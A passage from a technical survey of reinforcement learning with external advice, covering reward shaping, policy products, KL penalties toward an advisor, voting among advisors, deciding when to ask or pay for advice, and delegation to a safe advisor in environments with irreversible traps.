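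The learned potentials had the best results, but the guarantee that came with them was wrong. Harutyunyan and colleagues started Φ at zero. They argued that the extra rewards telescope to −Φ₀(s, a), the initial potential, so that the learner has nothing to add back. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The initial potential is what remains only for the very first move of training. For a state that the learner visits at time t, the sum starts at t, and so

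Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a),

where Φₜ is the potential at that time. By then it is no longer zero. Once the table has settled, −Φₜ is the total advice reward that the learner can expect from that point on, so Q′ contains the same bonuses as the plain scheme. This is hard to avoid: extra reward that faithfully reproduces an arbitrary bonus also reproduces its loops.

The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid with an advisor that gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. The learner with learned potentials never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. It did settle on that policy when it added the potential Φₜ back to its action values before choosing an action.

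The correction made the method safe, but when the advice was good, the corrected learner was slower than an unaided one. Rewarding the learner for following advice makes Φ more and more negative, while the learner's estimates still reflect older values of Φ. If the learner formed an estimate when Φ was −1 and Φ has since fallen to −1.5, adding Φ back makes the advised action look 0.5 worse than it is.

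The potential can change over time, and the sum still telescopes if each reward uses the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives. Bahrpeyma warns that learners that store and replay experience can break this rule. If they update only the new state's potential in an old reward, the terms no longer cancel.

### Keeping the advice out of the reward

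Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with a simpler one, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). It leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates Q from the real reward and Φ from the advice, in separate tables, and takes the action with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Since −Φ(s, a) is the advice reward expected from that action onward, the learner takes into account where the advice leads, not just the next suggestion. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode, reaching zero after C episodes. From then on the learner is an ordinary one, so the final policy doesn't depend on the advice. PIES is a form of fading advice, and it requires of the advisor only that the advice reward is bounded.

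In the two-by-two grid, PIES found the optimal policy with bad advice and learned slightly faster than an unaided learner with good advice. The speed-up was clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing, where Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice. They also chose C to suit the advice, using 5 for the bad advisor and 50 for the good one in the small grid, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much trusting a bad advisor for 50 episodes would hurt learning. A designer who doesn't know how good the advisor is can't choose C this way.

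Limiting episode length also helps, because ξ falls only when an episode ends. Early in training, a learner with ξ near 1 may still go in circles to collect the advice reward. The grid experiments stopped each episode after 100 or 10,000 steps.

### Multiplying two policies

The advice can also act directly on the learner's action probabilities. Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping multiplies the learner's probabilities by probabilities derived from feedback. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, adapted this to policy-gradient learners, which adjust their action probabilities directly. Such learners normally have to draw their actions from the policy they are training, so an advisor can't simply override them. Plisnier and colleagues' solution is to train the product itself. If the learner's own probabilities are L(a) and the advisor's are E(a), the learner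 acts with

π(a) = L(a) E(a) / Σ L(b) E(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and training adjusts L to increase the return of π.

Multiplying the learner's policy by the advisor's multiplies their odds. Suppose there are two actions, and the advisor gives the wrong one a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01. If the learner has no preference, it takes the right action 1% of the time. To make the two actions equally likely, its own odds have to be 99 to 1 in favour of the right action. To take the right action 99% of the time, they have to be 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. A neural network can express such odds, but it has to learn them from rewards it rarely receives at first.

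If the advisor gives an action a probability of zero, the product is also zero, whatever the learner prefers. If the advisor allows only one action, the product gives that action a probability of 1 for any L, so the gradient is zero and the learner stops learning in that state. Plisnier and colleagues reserve such advice for rules that the learner must never break. Ordinary advice needs to give every good action a nonzero probability.

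How much probability it needs depends on how often the advisor is wrong. Plisnier and colleagues made the advice easier to override by adding 1 to each of the advisor's probabilities before multiplying. The 0.99 and 0.01 become 1.99 and 1.01, so the advice shifts the odds by only about 2 to 1. For both versions, the table shows how many episodes a learner with no preferences of its own yet needs, on average, to reach its first success on the ten-step lock from earlier. Random play succeeds there once in 1,024 episodes.

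| Steps where the advisor is wrong | Advice of 0.99 to 0.01 | Softened advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 61 |
| 1 | 109 | 119 |
| 2 | 10,800 | 235 |
| 3 | 1.07 million | 464 |

Advice that is right at eight steps out of ten can therefore make learning ten times slower than random play if the advisor is too confident. With softened advice, the same advisor makes learning four times faster. Advice speeds up learning only if it is useful on average when each suggestion is weighted by how strongly the advisor makes it.

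Plisnier and colleagues tested the softened version on a grid of five rooms. The advisor had learned to cross a similar grid with two doors in different places. Its advice was partly wrong, but a new learner still learned much faster with it than without it. When they instead continued training the advisor's policy on the new grid, it had great difficulty adapting because it gave nearly all the probability to one move in each position and so rarely tried others.

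In another task, a simulated robot had to dock at a charging station without falling off a table. One simple rule turned it away from the edges, and another turned it to face the right way near the station. Training the product of the learner's policy and the rules' advice worked better than letting the rules override the learner's actions and training its policy as if it had chosen the substituted actions itself.

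Plisnier and colleagues prove how advice affects the gradient only when the advice allows a single action or favours none. For advice between these extremes, their evidence that the learner still finds a good policy is experimental. The advisor also has to remain available after training because it is part of the policy, and where its advice was good, the learner may never have learned to favour any action without it.

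### Penalties for departing from the advisor

A designer can also penalize the learner for disagreeing with its advisor. *Soft Action Priors* (Centa and Preux, 2023) starts from a theory of reinforcement learning in which a learner has a prior, a probability for each action before it considers any rewards. Most researchers make all actions equally likely. If the prior is instead the advisor's policy E, the theory adds log E(a) to the reward for action a. This lowers the reward by 0.01 for an action to which the advisor gives a probability of 0.99, and by 4.6 for one to which it gives 0.01. An action with a probability of zero has an infinite penalty.

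Unlike the advice in the product of policies, this penalty is part of the objective the learner maximises, so learning doesn't remove it. Suppose the long-route advisor gives probability 0.97 to its preferred move and 0.01 to each of the others. The short route gains 1.25 but departs from the advice three times, for a total discounted penalty of 11.2. The long route is therefore optimal as long as the penalty stays in place.

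The strength of the penalty therefore matters. A common version subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's policy and the advisor's. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to E(a) × exp(Q(a)/β), where E(a) is the advisor's probability for the action and Q(a) is the action's value. The same formula applies to language models penalized for moving away from their starting model. If the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one, but the advisor gives the wrong one a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01, the fully trained learner behaves as follows.

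| Strength of the penalty, β | Final probability of the right action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

More training doesn't change these figures. The designer has to reduce β to zero to guarantee the optimal policy regardless of the advisor's errors, and the good actions still need some probability while the penalty lasts. Huang and colleagues' language agents showed this effect when the weight on a weaker advisor stayed constant.

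Centa and Preux measured the harm on 1,000 random grids of 20 by 20 squares. Their advisors were trained learners whose policies they had reversed in a few states, so that each advisor favoured the worst actions there. They chose these states at random but gave more weight to valuable ones, which usually lay near the best route. When the advisor had only three bad states, learners with a constant penalty did worse than learners with no advice. An advisor typically visited about 130 different states during training, so even one that was right in almost all of them could do harm.

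The remedy is to scale the penalty in each state by a separate weight between 0 and 1. The learner adjusts these weights along with its value estimates, so that the two together predict its rewards as well as possible. When the advice was bad in three states, learners with these weights still beat learners without advice. With a perfect advisor, they did as well as learners with a constant penalty. The weights did not separate good advice from bad very sharply, averaging 0.30 in the states with bad advice and 0.43 elsewhere, partly because weights in rarely visited states stayed near their starting value of 0.5.

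Centa and Preux then used the best of several PPO learners as the advisor on five simulated robot tasks. With a constant penalty, new learners made no progress on two of the tasks, and they tended to copy the advisor quickly and then get worse. With adjustable weights, learners beat unaided PPO on four of the five. The constant penalty did well at controlling a humanoid robot, but apparently because it made the learner's movements less random, regardless of the quality of the advice. The reward for this task includes a large deduction for forceful movements, and when Centa and Preux cut that deduction to a hundredth of its size, the advantage disappeared.

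A proof shows that training with the adjustable weights converges, but not that it converges to the optimal policy. The weight may stay above zero where the advisor is wrong, and even a weight of 0.3 can make the wrong action look better.

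## Handling wrong, noisy and costly advice

A learner that adjusts its trust in an advisor, as Centa and Preux's did, may still follow wrong advice in some states. How well the learner can protect itself depends on why the advice is wrong. Asking the same question again exposes occasional slips, because the answers vary, but it doesn't expose a false belief about the task, which produces the same wrong answer every time.

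### Five kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example in the gridworld | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | One suggestion in five names a move picked at random | Ask again or ask others, and take the most common answer |
| Consistent bias | The advisor knows only the long route | Test the advice against rewards, state by state |
| Shared between advisors | Five advisors all learned from someone who knew only the long route | Find an advisor with a different source of knowledge, or test against rewards |
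| Outdated | The exit has moved since the advisor made the suggestion | Discard old suggestions and ask again |
| Too general | "Always move right", which works in the middle row but leads from the start into a pit | State when the advice applies |

Asking again is the wrong remedy for a biased advisor, because it uses more queries and reinforces the mistake. It also doesn't help with outdated advice if the advisor hasn't noticed the change. Rewards can eventually expose any of these errors, but only if the learner tries actions other than those advised.

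### A rule about ladders

Advice can be too general even when it sounds harmless. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its baby. After they removed the game's enemies, the learner found a nearly optimal policy without advice. When they added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", learning got worse, and the learner kept climbing down ladders and back up.

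The rule raised the estimated value of going up above the values of the other actions. Such a boost can compound, because it is added to estimates that already include it. Suppose the rule keeps the estimate for going up at least 1 above the rest, and γ = 0.9. If V is the value of being on the ladder, an action that leaves the kangaroo there is worth 0.9V, so going up is worth at least 0.9V + 1. V is therefore at least 0.9V + 1, so it is at least 10, even if the ladder leads to no reward. Stepping back onto the ladder from the floor above then appears to be worth at least 9.

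It is hard to tell how much damage the rule did, because Golivand and colleagues describe the loop only in words. Their table reports how many of three reference rules, written by GPT-5, the trained policy followed. The policy followed all three without advice, with the ladder rule alone and with reward shaping alone, but only two with the ladder rule and reward shaping combined.

They instead let the learner ask for advice. After each round of training, it asked an expert about the state in which it was least sure what to do. The expert named an action and could add a reason. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the expert might say to go up because oxygen is low. The learner then applied this advice whenever oxygen was low, whether or not divers were nearby. Without a reason, it applied the advice only to states with exactly the same description. The table shows the share of reference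 rules that the trained policies followed.

| Game and number of questions | No advice | Action only | Action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo with a monkey as an enemy, 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Seaquest, 5 | 21% | 44% | 75% |

Golivand and colleagues didn't test these questions in the version without enemies, so the results don't show that asking would have prevented the loop. Stating a condition is also not enough by itself, because the condition can be too broad, as "on a ladder" was in the ladder rule.

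### Voting

Random errors matter less if a learner can consult several advisors. Suppose five advisors choose between two actions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

With eleven such advisors, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if each of the five advisors is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. A learner with this information could do the opposite of what the majority advises and be right 68% of the time, just as policy shaping can use labels that are usually wrong if their consistency is known.

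An accuracy of 40% can be enough when there are four possible actions, since guessing is right only 25% of the time. If the advisors' errors are spread evenly over the three wrong actions, the most common of five suggestions is right 51% of the time, with ties broken at random.

Shared errors reduce or remove the benefit of voting. If all five advisors repeat what one source told them, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single advisor. Partly shared errors are more typical. Suppose each advisor is right 90% of the time in three quarters of the states but 10% of the time in the rest, where the obvious move is a mistake. Each still averages 70%, but the majority of five is right only about 75% of the time. Adding more advisors of this kind won't raise that figure, because in the difficult states a larger vote makes the wrong answer more certain.

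Asking one language model the same question five times is a poor substitute for asking five advisors. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* notes that a model given the same prompt again tends to repeat its mistake.

### Learning whom to trust

A simple vote gives every advisor the same weight in every state. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Level Actor-Critic Using Multiple Teachers*, had the learner work out from rewards whom to follow in each state. Their learner has two policies. The upper one chooses whom to follow, either one of the advisors or the learner itself. The lower one is the learner's own policy for choosing actions. After each move, both learn from the same quantity,

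r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the learner's estimate of a state's value. Suppose V is 0.50, the upper policy picks advisor B, and B's suggestion leads to a state with a value of 0.60. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the result is 0.094. The upper policy becomes more likely to pick B in similar states, and the lower policy becomes more likely to choose the same action without B. Unlike MAMBA, this method doesn't need advisors that can take over and finish an episode.

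In one test, the learner had to fetch a key in the left room, unlock a door and reach a goal in the right room. One advisor gave good advice only in the left room and the other only in the right room. With both, the learner came close to the optimal policy within 100,000 steps. It also learned with the left-room advisor alone, though less well. The right-room advisor alone did not help because its random suggestions in the left room kept the learner from getting through the door.

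A simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and put it somewhere else gave a similar result. The learner succeeded when it had one advisor for picking up and another for placing, and it followed the placing advisor more often once it held the box. It failed with either advisor alone. Choosing an advisor at random in each state sometimes worked in the two rooms but not with the robot arm.

With one optimal advisor and several random ones, the method still solved the two-room task within 100,000 steps. When all three advisors were noisy, the learner did well in the two-room task, but it needed about a million steps to catch up with an unaided learner in a hopping task and had trouble recovering at all with the robot arm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bad advice early in training distorted the value estimates that the learner needs to recognise bad advice. They assumed that advice was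 free and always available, and that no advisor was hostile.

### Advice with stated uncertainty

An agent needs experience to learn which advisors to trust, but an advisor can say from the start how sure it is. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) represents advice as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. This distinguishes an advisor that thinks a move is equally likely to be good or bad (b = d = 0.5) from one that knows nothing about the move (u = 1), whereas an ordinary probability would be 0.5 for both.

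Before training, the learner combines these opinions with its starting policy. If it would take an action with probability p, the combined probability is

p(b + u) / [p(b + u) + (1 − p)(d + u)].

The advice multiplies the odds of the action by (b + u)/(d + u). Suppose an advisor warns that a square contains a hole, with b = 0, d = 0.5 and u = 0.5. This halves the odds of a move into that square. With four equally likely moves, the probability of that move falls from 0.25 to 0.143, or 0.16 after rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1.

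An advisor that is entirely for an action multiplies the action's odds by 1/u, where u is the uncertainty, and one that is entirely against it divides the odds by the same factor. The factor is 5 for an uncertainty of 0.2 but only 1.25 for an uncertainty of 0.8. With no uncertainty, a warning reduces the action's starting probability to zero, even if the warning is wrong.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) tested this on a 12-by-12 frozen lake grid in which a fifth of the squares were holes. Either a program or one of the two researchers gave advice once, before training. The table shows how many of the 10,000 training episodes ended at the goal, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, 698 did.

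| Stated uncertainty | Program, all squares | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% of squares | Person, 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Advice helped significantly up to an uncertainty of 0.4. From 0.6 upwards, the advised learner's results did not differ statistically significantly from an unaided learner's, and in one case they were worse. A person who commented on only 10% of the squares was nearly as useful as a program that commented on all of them, as long as the stated uncertainty was low.

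However, both advisors could see the whole map, and the researchers set the advisors' stated uncertainty artificially. The advice did not become less accurate as that uncertainty rose. The experiment therefore measures how much benefit a learner loses by discounting good advice. It doesn't show whether stated uncertainty protects a learner from bad advice. Testing that would require advisors that are wrong more often when they say they are unsure.

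The 2024 experiments came closer to this with two people who each knew part of the map. Each was less certain about squares farther from their own corner, and each commented on 10% of the squares. The learner succeeded in 7,552 episodes when the advisors were at the start and the goal, and in 4,925 when they were in the other two corners, compared with 607 without advice. Partial knowledge was evidently enough to help, although these advisors, too, stayed silent about distant squares instead of guessing.

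### When to ask

If advice is limited, it also matters when the learner gets it. The simplest rule is to use it all at the beginning, when the learner knows least. Torrey and Taylor compared this with importance advising, which saves suggestions for states where the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

using the advisor's Q values. In the gridworld, with optimal values, importance is 16.6 at the start, where moving right leads into a pit, and 18.1 and 19 in the squares directly above the pits. It is below 2 everywhere else. An advisor with only a few suggestions would therefore use them next to the pits. But if the learner already avoids the pits, these suggestions are wasted. To prevent this, the learner can announce its next move so that the advisor corrects only mistakes, or the advisor can try to predict the move.

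In Pac-Man, with an advisor of the same kind as the learner, importance advising did slightly better than advising early, and correcting mistakes in the moves the learner announced did better still. Advising on predicted mistakes also beat importance advising, with 79% to 86% of the learner's moves predicted correctly. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, predictions were right only about half the time, and advising on predicted mistakes was then no better than advising early. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each advisor and reported the best, so an untuned advisor may do less well.

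A black-box advisor doesn't reveal its Q values, so the learner may have to decide when to ask for advice. It could ask when its own value estimates are uncertain or when it reaches an unfamiliar state. But its estimates can become certain, and the states familiar, before it has learned a good policy. To avoid this problem, the learner in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) asks when a state is new compared with those it has already received advice on, however often it has visited that state.

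To measure this, they used two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other is trained to reproduce its outputs, but only in states where the learner has received advice. The larger the gap between the two outputs, the more likely the learner is to ask for advice. The second network trains on one state at a time and partly forgets earlier ones, so the learner occasionally asks about them again, which could also help it replace outdated advice.

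The difference was clearest in a gridworld with 100,000 training steps, where an advisor that knew the shortest path became available only after step 25,000. The learners that relied on uncertainty or on unfamiliar states had settled on poor policies by then and hardly benefited from the advisor. The learner that relied on its advice record still learned from it.

### Too much advice

More advice can hurt a learner's performance even if every suggestion is right. When the advisor was present from the start of the same gridworld, a learner that used a budget of 5,000 suggestions straight away did well. With a budget of 50,000, its performance collapsed. It had spent half its training carrying out the advisor's moves and had too little experience of the results of its own. The rules based on uncertainty and novelty avoided most of this harm because they left much of the larger budget unused.

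Ilhan and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in simplified Atari games with 1.5 million training steps. In Space Invaders, the area under the learning curve was 125,000 without advice, 149,000 with 50,000 early suggestions, and 124,000 with 250,000 suggestions. No rule for when to ask for advice was best in every game. In Asterix, following the advisor for many steps in a row seemed important, while in Breakout it was better to ask less often. With the larger advice budget, even asking at random did well on average, because the learner still chose many of its own moves.

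A learner may also need less advice if it reuses old suggestions. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), the learner trains a network to imitate the advice it has received so far. To check whether this advice covers a new state, it runs the network several times with random parts switched off. If the outputs agree, the state is probably similar to one it has had advice about, and the learner can use the imitated suggestion. Otherwise, it relies on its own policy. Reuse significantly improved learning in three Atari games, even when the learner asked for all its advice at the start.

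The agreement check detects unfamiliar states but doesn't catch mistaken advice. An imitator can be confident about a suggestion that was always wrong or has become outdated, and reusing that suggestion repeats the error many times.

### Paying for advice

The September 2026 study *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* weighs the benefit of a suggestion against its cost, which none of the rules for asking described above does. It also treats obtaining a suggestion and following it as separate decisions.

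Before buying, the learner predicts the possible answers and what it would do after each. Suppose its own choice is worth 0.50. It expects a 30% chance of a suggestion worth 0.60 that it would follow, a 50% chance of hearing its own choice repeated, and a 20% chance of an answer it couldn't use. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. The learner buys if

expected gain − β ≥ c,

where c is the price and β is a margin for error in the estimate. With β = 0.005 and c = 0.01, it buys. If it expected to make the same move whatever the answer, the gain would be zero and it would not.

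After buying a suggestion, the learner checks the suggested action against its own value estimates and may reject it. It follows the suggestion only if the action's lowest plausible value is at most ε below the highest plausible value of any action, and if its best estimate of the action's value is no lower than its best estimate for the action it would have chosen itself. This resembles Xue and colleagues' value-based intervention, except that it uses the learner's values. If the suggested action's lowest plausible value is 0.55 and the highest plausible value of any action is 0.70, the gap is 0.15, so the first condition holds for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.1.

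The loss from poor buying decisions is limited if β is at least as large as the error in the estimate. Any suggestion the learner buys then has a true gain of at least c. If the learner declines a suggestion, the true gain is less than c + 2β, so it misses a net gain of less than 2β. These bounds apply to each decision separately and don't account for whether the learner should save its budget for later.

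Reuse can make an expensive suggestion worthwhile. If a call produces a good suggestion with probability η, each use of it reduces the loss from g to ε, and the learner can use it m times, the call is worth at least

ηm(g − ε) − c.

With η = 0.7, g = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, using a piece of advice once doesn't justify asking for it, but using it four times does, assuming the situation repeats unchanged. The researchers also tried to test what happens to stored advice after a goal moves, but the result was inconclusive because the learners had used nearly all their budget before the move.

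The main experiment used two tasks from BabyAI, a set of gridworlds with written instructions. In both tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal, the learner has to go to a particular object. The advisors were two small language models, the 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. All the learners started from the same partly trained state and played 60 episodes, with at most 60 calls to the advisor per episode. The table gives average returns over 20 runs with the smaller advisor, with the total number of calls in brackets.

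| Rule | GoToObj | GoToLocal |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 (0) | 0.124 (0) |
| Always ask | 0.056 (3,408) | 0.054 (3,413) |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 (557) | 0.111 (585) |
| Ask by value, no margin | 0.117 (139) | 0.107 (156) |
| Ask by value, margin estimated from data | 0.122 (75) | 0.116 (59) |
| Ask by value, formally guaranteed margin | 0.093 (0) | 0.124 (0) |

Asking every time was worse than never asking. The advisors' mistakes replaced the choices of an improving learner, as happens when advice keeps a constant weight. On GoToObj, asking by value raised the return by 0.029 with the smaller advisor and 0.030 with the larger one, while using over 97% fewer calls than asking every time. On GoToLocal, asking by value did not help with either advisor, though the learner requested about 60 suggestions.

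Even the gain on GoToObj may have little to do with choosing the right moments to ask. The researchers let other learners make the same number of calls, either at random times or at the beginning. Asking by value did better than random timing only on GoToObj with the smaller advisor, and it was never distinguishable from asking early. The benefit seems to have come from getting a small amount of advice, and it was mostly temporary. In a longer run on GoToObj, the lead over a learner that never asked had shrunk to 0.016 by episode 500 and was no longer statistically significant.

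The formal guarantee required a margin of about 2.14, more than any return available in these tasks, so the learner never asked for advice. A margin of about 0.002 worked but had no guarantee. It covered the error in 97% of test cases overall, but in only 47% of those where the estimated gain was positive, the only cases where the learner might ask for advice.

The check on bought suggestions had mixed results too. When the researchers corrupted some of the advice, the learner still followed about 47% of the corrupted suggestions and rejected about a third of the correct ones. With half the advice corrupted, removing the check raised returns slightly, by 0.022 on one task and 0.026 on the other, although the 0.022 gain could be due to chance.

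The learner asked for advice less often when calls were penalized. On GoToObj, it made about four calls per episode with no penalty, about one every two episodes with a penalty of 0.01, and none with a penalty of 0.05. But in a separate test on a task it could already solve, it still made about 90 calls.

The rule did time its calls well in an artificial combination lock, where the researchers could calculate each call's exact value and set the margin from it. The learner achieved 47% of the improvement possible with perfect advice while making 0.12 calls per episode, compared with 7.8 for a learner that always took advice. The first learner's difficulties in BabyAI may therefore come more from poor estimates of a suggestion's value than from the rule.

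## When a mistake cannot be undone

A learner that falls into a pit in the gridworld starts again in the next episode, so it loses only some reward and time by following bad advice. A surgical robot or a spacecraft cannot start again, and one wrong action can lead it into a trap, a state from which it can never regain the long-term value it has lost. In these settings, the advisor can be much worse than the baseline at earning reward, but it has to stay out of traps.

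### Two environments that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments and two actions, a and b. In the first environment, a earns a reward of 1 every time, while b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the learner does next. In the second, the actions are swapped. Before its first move, the learner cannot tell which environment it is in.

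Suppose the learner starts with action a with probability p. If it survives, it knows which action is safe and makes no more mistakes. If it doesn't, it loses about 1 on each of the T steps. Its expected regret is therefore about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to about T, so any learning method has an expected regret of at least about T/2 in one of the two environments.

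Most guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid the case where a mistake cannot be undone. Some, like the guarantee for REGAL.C, assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the learner to the start after each one or compare it only with what it could still have achieved after its earlier episodes. Under that comparison, a learner stuck in a trap has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there.

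Q-learning must keep exploring in order to converge, which makes an irreversible mistake more likely. A learner in the first environment that already prefers a, but moves at random 5% of the time, takes b on 2.5% of its steps, so it has a 92% chance of falling into the trap within 100 steps. Zhan and Taylor's result that a finite number of bad suggestions does no lasting harm also doesn't hold here, since one bad suggestion can be enough to trap the learner.

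Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the problem extends beyond Q-learning. They consider learners that are certain to become optimal eventually in any environment a computer could simulate, where "optimal" means only doing as well as possible from wherever the learner has ended up. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, because however often a course of action has failed, there is a possible environment in which the next attempt brings the maximum reward forever. Eventually the learner either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so (they call this being incapacitated). The theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever. A learner that weighs the risks may sensibly stop exploring, but then it may never find the best policy.

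### Handing over a step

In Kosoy's setting, delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can either act or delegate at each step. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, which has the same effect as if the learner had taken it. The learner sees the action and the state that follows. In the two-environment example, an advisor that avoids traps takes a in the first environment and b in the second, so the learner can identify its environment after delegating once.

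Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

1. It never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
2. It takes a long-term optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

To define long-term value, Kosoy multiplies discounted returns by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and lets γ approach 1. Temporary losses then shrink to zero. Missing a reward of 1 on each of ten steps lowers the value by at most 0.1 when γ = 0.99, and by at most 0.001 when γ = 0.9999. But entering the trap in the example loses nearly all the value however close γ is to 1. An action satisfies the first condition if, in this limit, the best value achievable after it is as high as before. An action is long-term optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

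The first condition allows the advisor to waste time, and the second requires very little skill. Consider a bandit, a task with only one state, in which one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. There are no traps, so an advisor that chooses at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. A learner that always delegates to it loses an average of 0.9 per step forever. An unaided learner would soon find the good action, so the advisor's regret ratio ρ grows without limit, and a learner whose only use for advice is to follow it should ignore this advisor. In an environment with traps, an advisor that chose at random among the safe actions could save the learner from losing everything.

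Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that a previous version needed a better advisor, one whose most likely action was optimal. In that version, only the advisor could see the reward. A learner that sees the reward can work out which of the advisor's safe actions are good, so the advisor only has to take a good one occasionally.

### How the learner decides when to delegate

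The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. One of the hypotheses must be true, and the advisor in each must be ε-sane for the environment it describes. The learner then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each interval of a fixed length, it draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities.
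2. It works out an optimal policy for that hypothesis, using only actions that the advisor would take with a probability above ε.
3. Before each move, it checks whether the advisor might take the planned action under every surviving hypothesis. If so, the learner takes the action. If not, it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
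5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the learner discards its current hypothesis, then until the interval ends it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

The third step relies on the advisor being sane. A sane advisor never takes a fatal action, so any action it might take, however rarely, must be safe. Without the fifth step, the learner could delegate forever because of a far-fetched hypothesis in which its plan is fatal. This step might make the learner discard the true hypothesis, but the probability of that is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% with ten hypotheses and η = 0.001.

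The learner eventually stops delegating because it learns from each delegation. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and differ only about action x. Under one, x is the best action and the advisor takes it 10% of the time. Under the other, x leads to a trap and the advisor never takes it. A learner that plans to take x therefore delegates. If the advisor takes x, the learner knows the first hypothesis is true. If not, the odds in favour of that hypothesis fall by 10%. With η = 0.01, the learner discards it after at most 44 delegations. If the advisor took x only 1% of the time, this could take 458 delegations. A less skilled advisor has to help more often, but it doesn't put the learner in more danger.

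### What the guarantee promises

Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. For a long enough horizon, Kosoy proves that the learner's average regret per step is less than

C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) / H]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, t reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant that the paper does not specify. The number of delegations is, with high probability, at most of the order of

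[N⁶ (ln N)³ × (1/ε + A)³ × H]^(1/4).

The table shows how the two bounds change, ignoring logarithms and assuming that 1/ε is much larger than A.

| Change | Bound on regret per step | Bound on delegations |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 100 times as long | divided by 3.2 | multiplied by 3.2 |
| ε ten times smaller | multiplied by 1.8 | multiplied by 5.6 |
| Ten times as many hypotheses | multiplied by 32 | multiplied by 32 |

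When the horizon grows 100-fold, the delegation bound grows only about threefold, so the learner acts alone on a growing share of steps. The advisor's skill, represented by ε, has a fairly small effect on regret, and the number of hypotheses matters far more. With ten times as many hypotheses, the horizon would have to be a million times as long to give the same regret per step.

The regret bound is also very loose. Average regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it falls below 1. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, and assuming that recoverable mistakes add no regret, this requires a horizon longer than 32 million steps. The theorem shows that a learner can overcome the two-environment problem with a little help, but it doesn't indicate how well one would do in practice. The designer also has to choose η and the interval length in advance for a particular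 horizon.

### One slip in a thousand

The advisor has to be perfectly safe, and even a small chance of a fatal error matters because each delegation adds to the total risk. If each delegation carries a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, the probability of at least one in 100 delegations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A 100-fold longer horizon might require 316 delegations, which would raise the probability to 27%. To keep the total risk of 100 delegations below 1%, the advisor would have to make a fatal error less than about once in 10,000 delegations.

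An advisor's slips can also undermine the learner's own decisions. Suppose the advisor takes a fatal action 0.1% of the time, and the true hypothesis assigns the action that probability. The learner's check counts an action as safe if the advisor might take it, so the fatal action passes. If that action looks best under a mistaken hypothesis, the learner may take it without asking. The check could instead require the advisor's probability of taking an action to exceed some threshold, but this works only if the advisor's slips are much rarer than its good actions.

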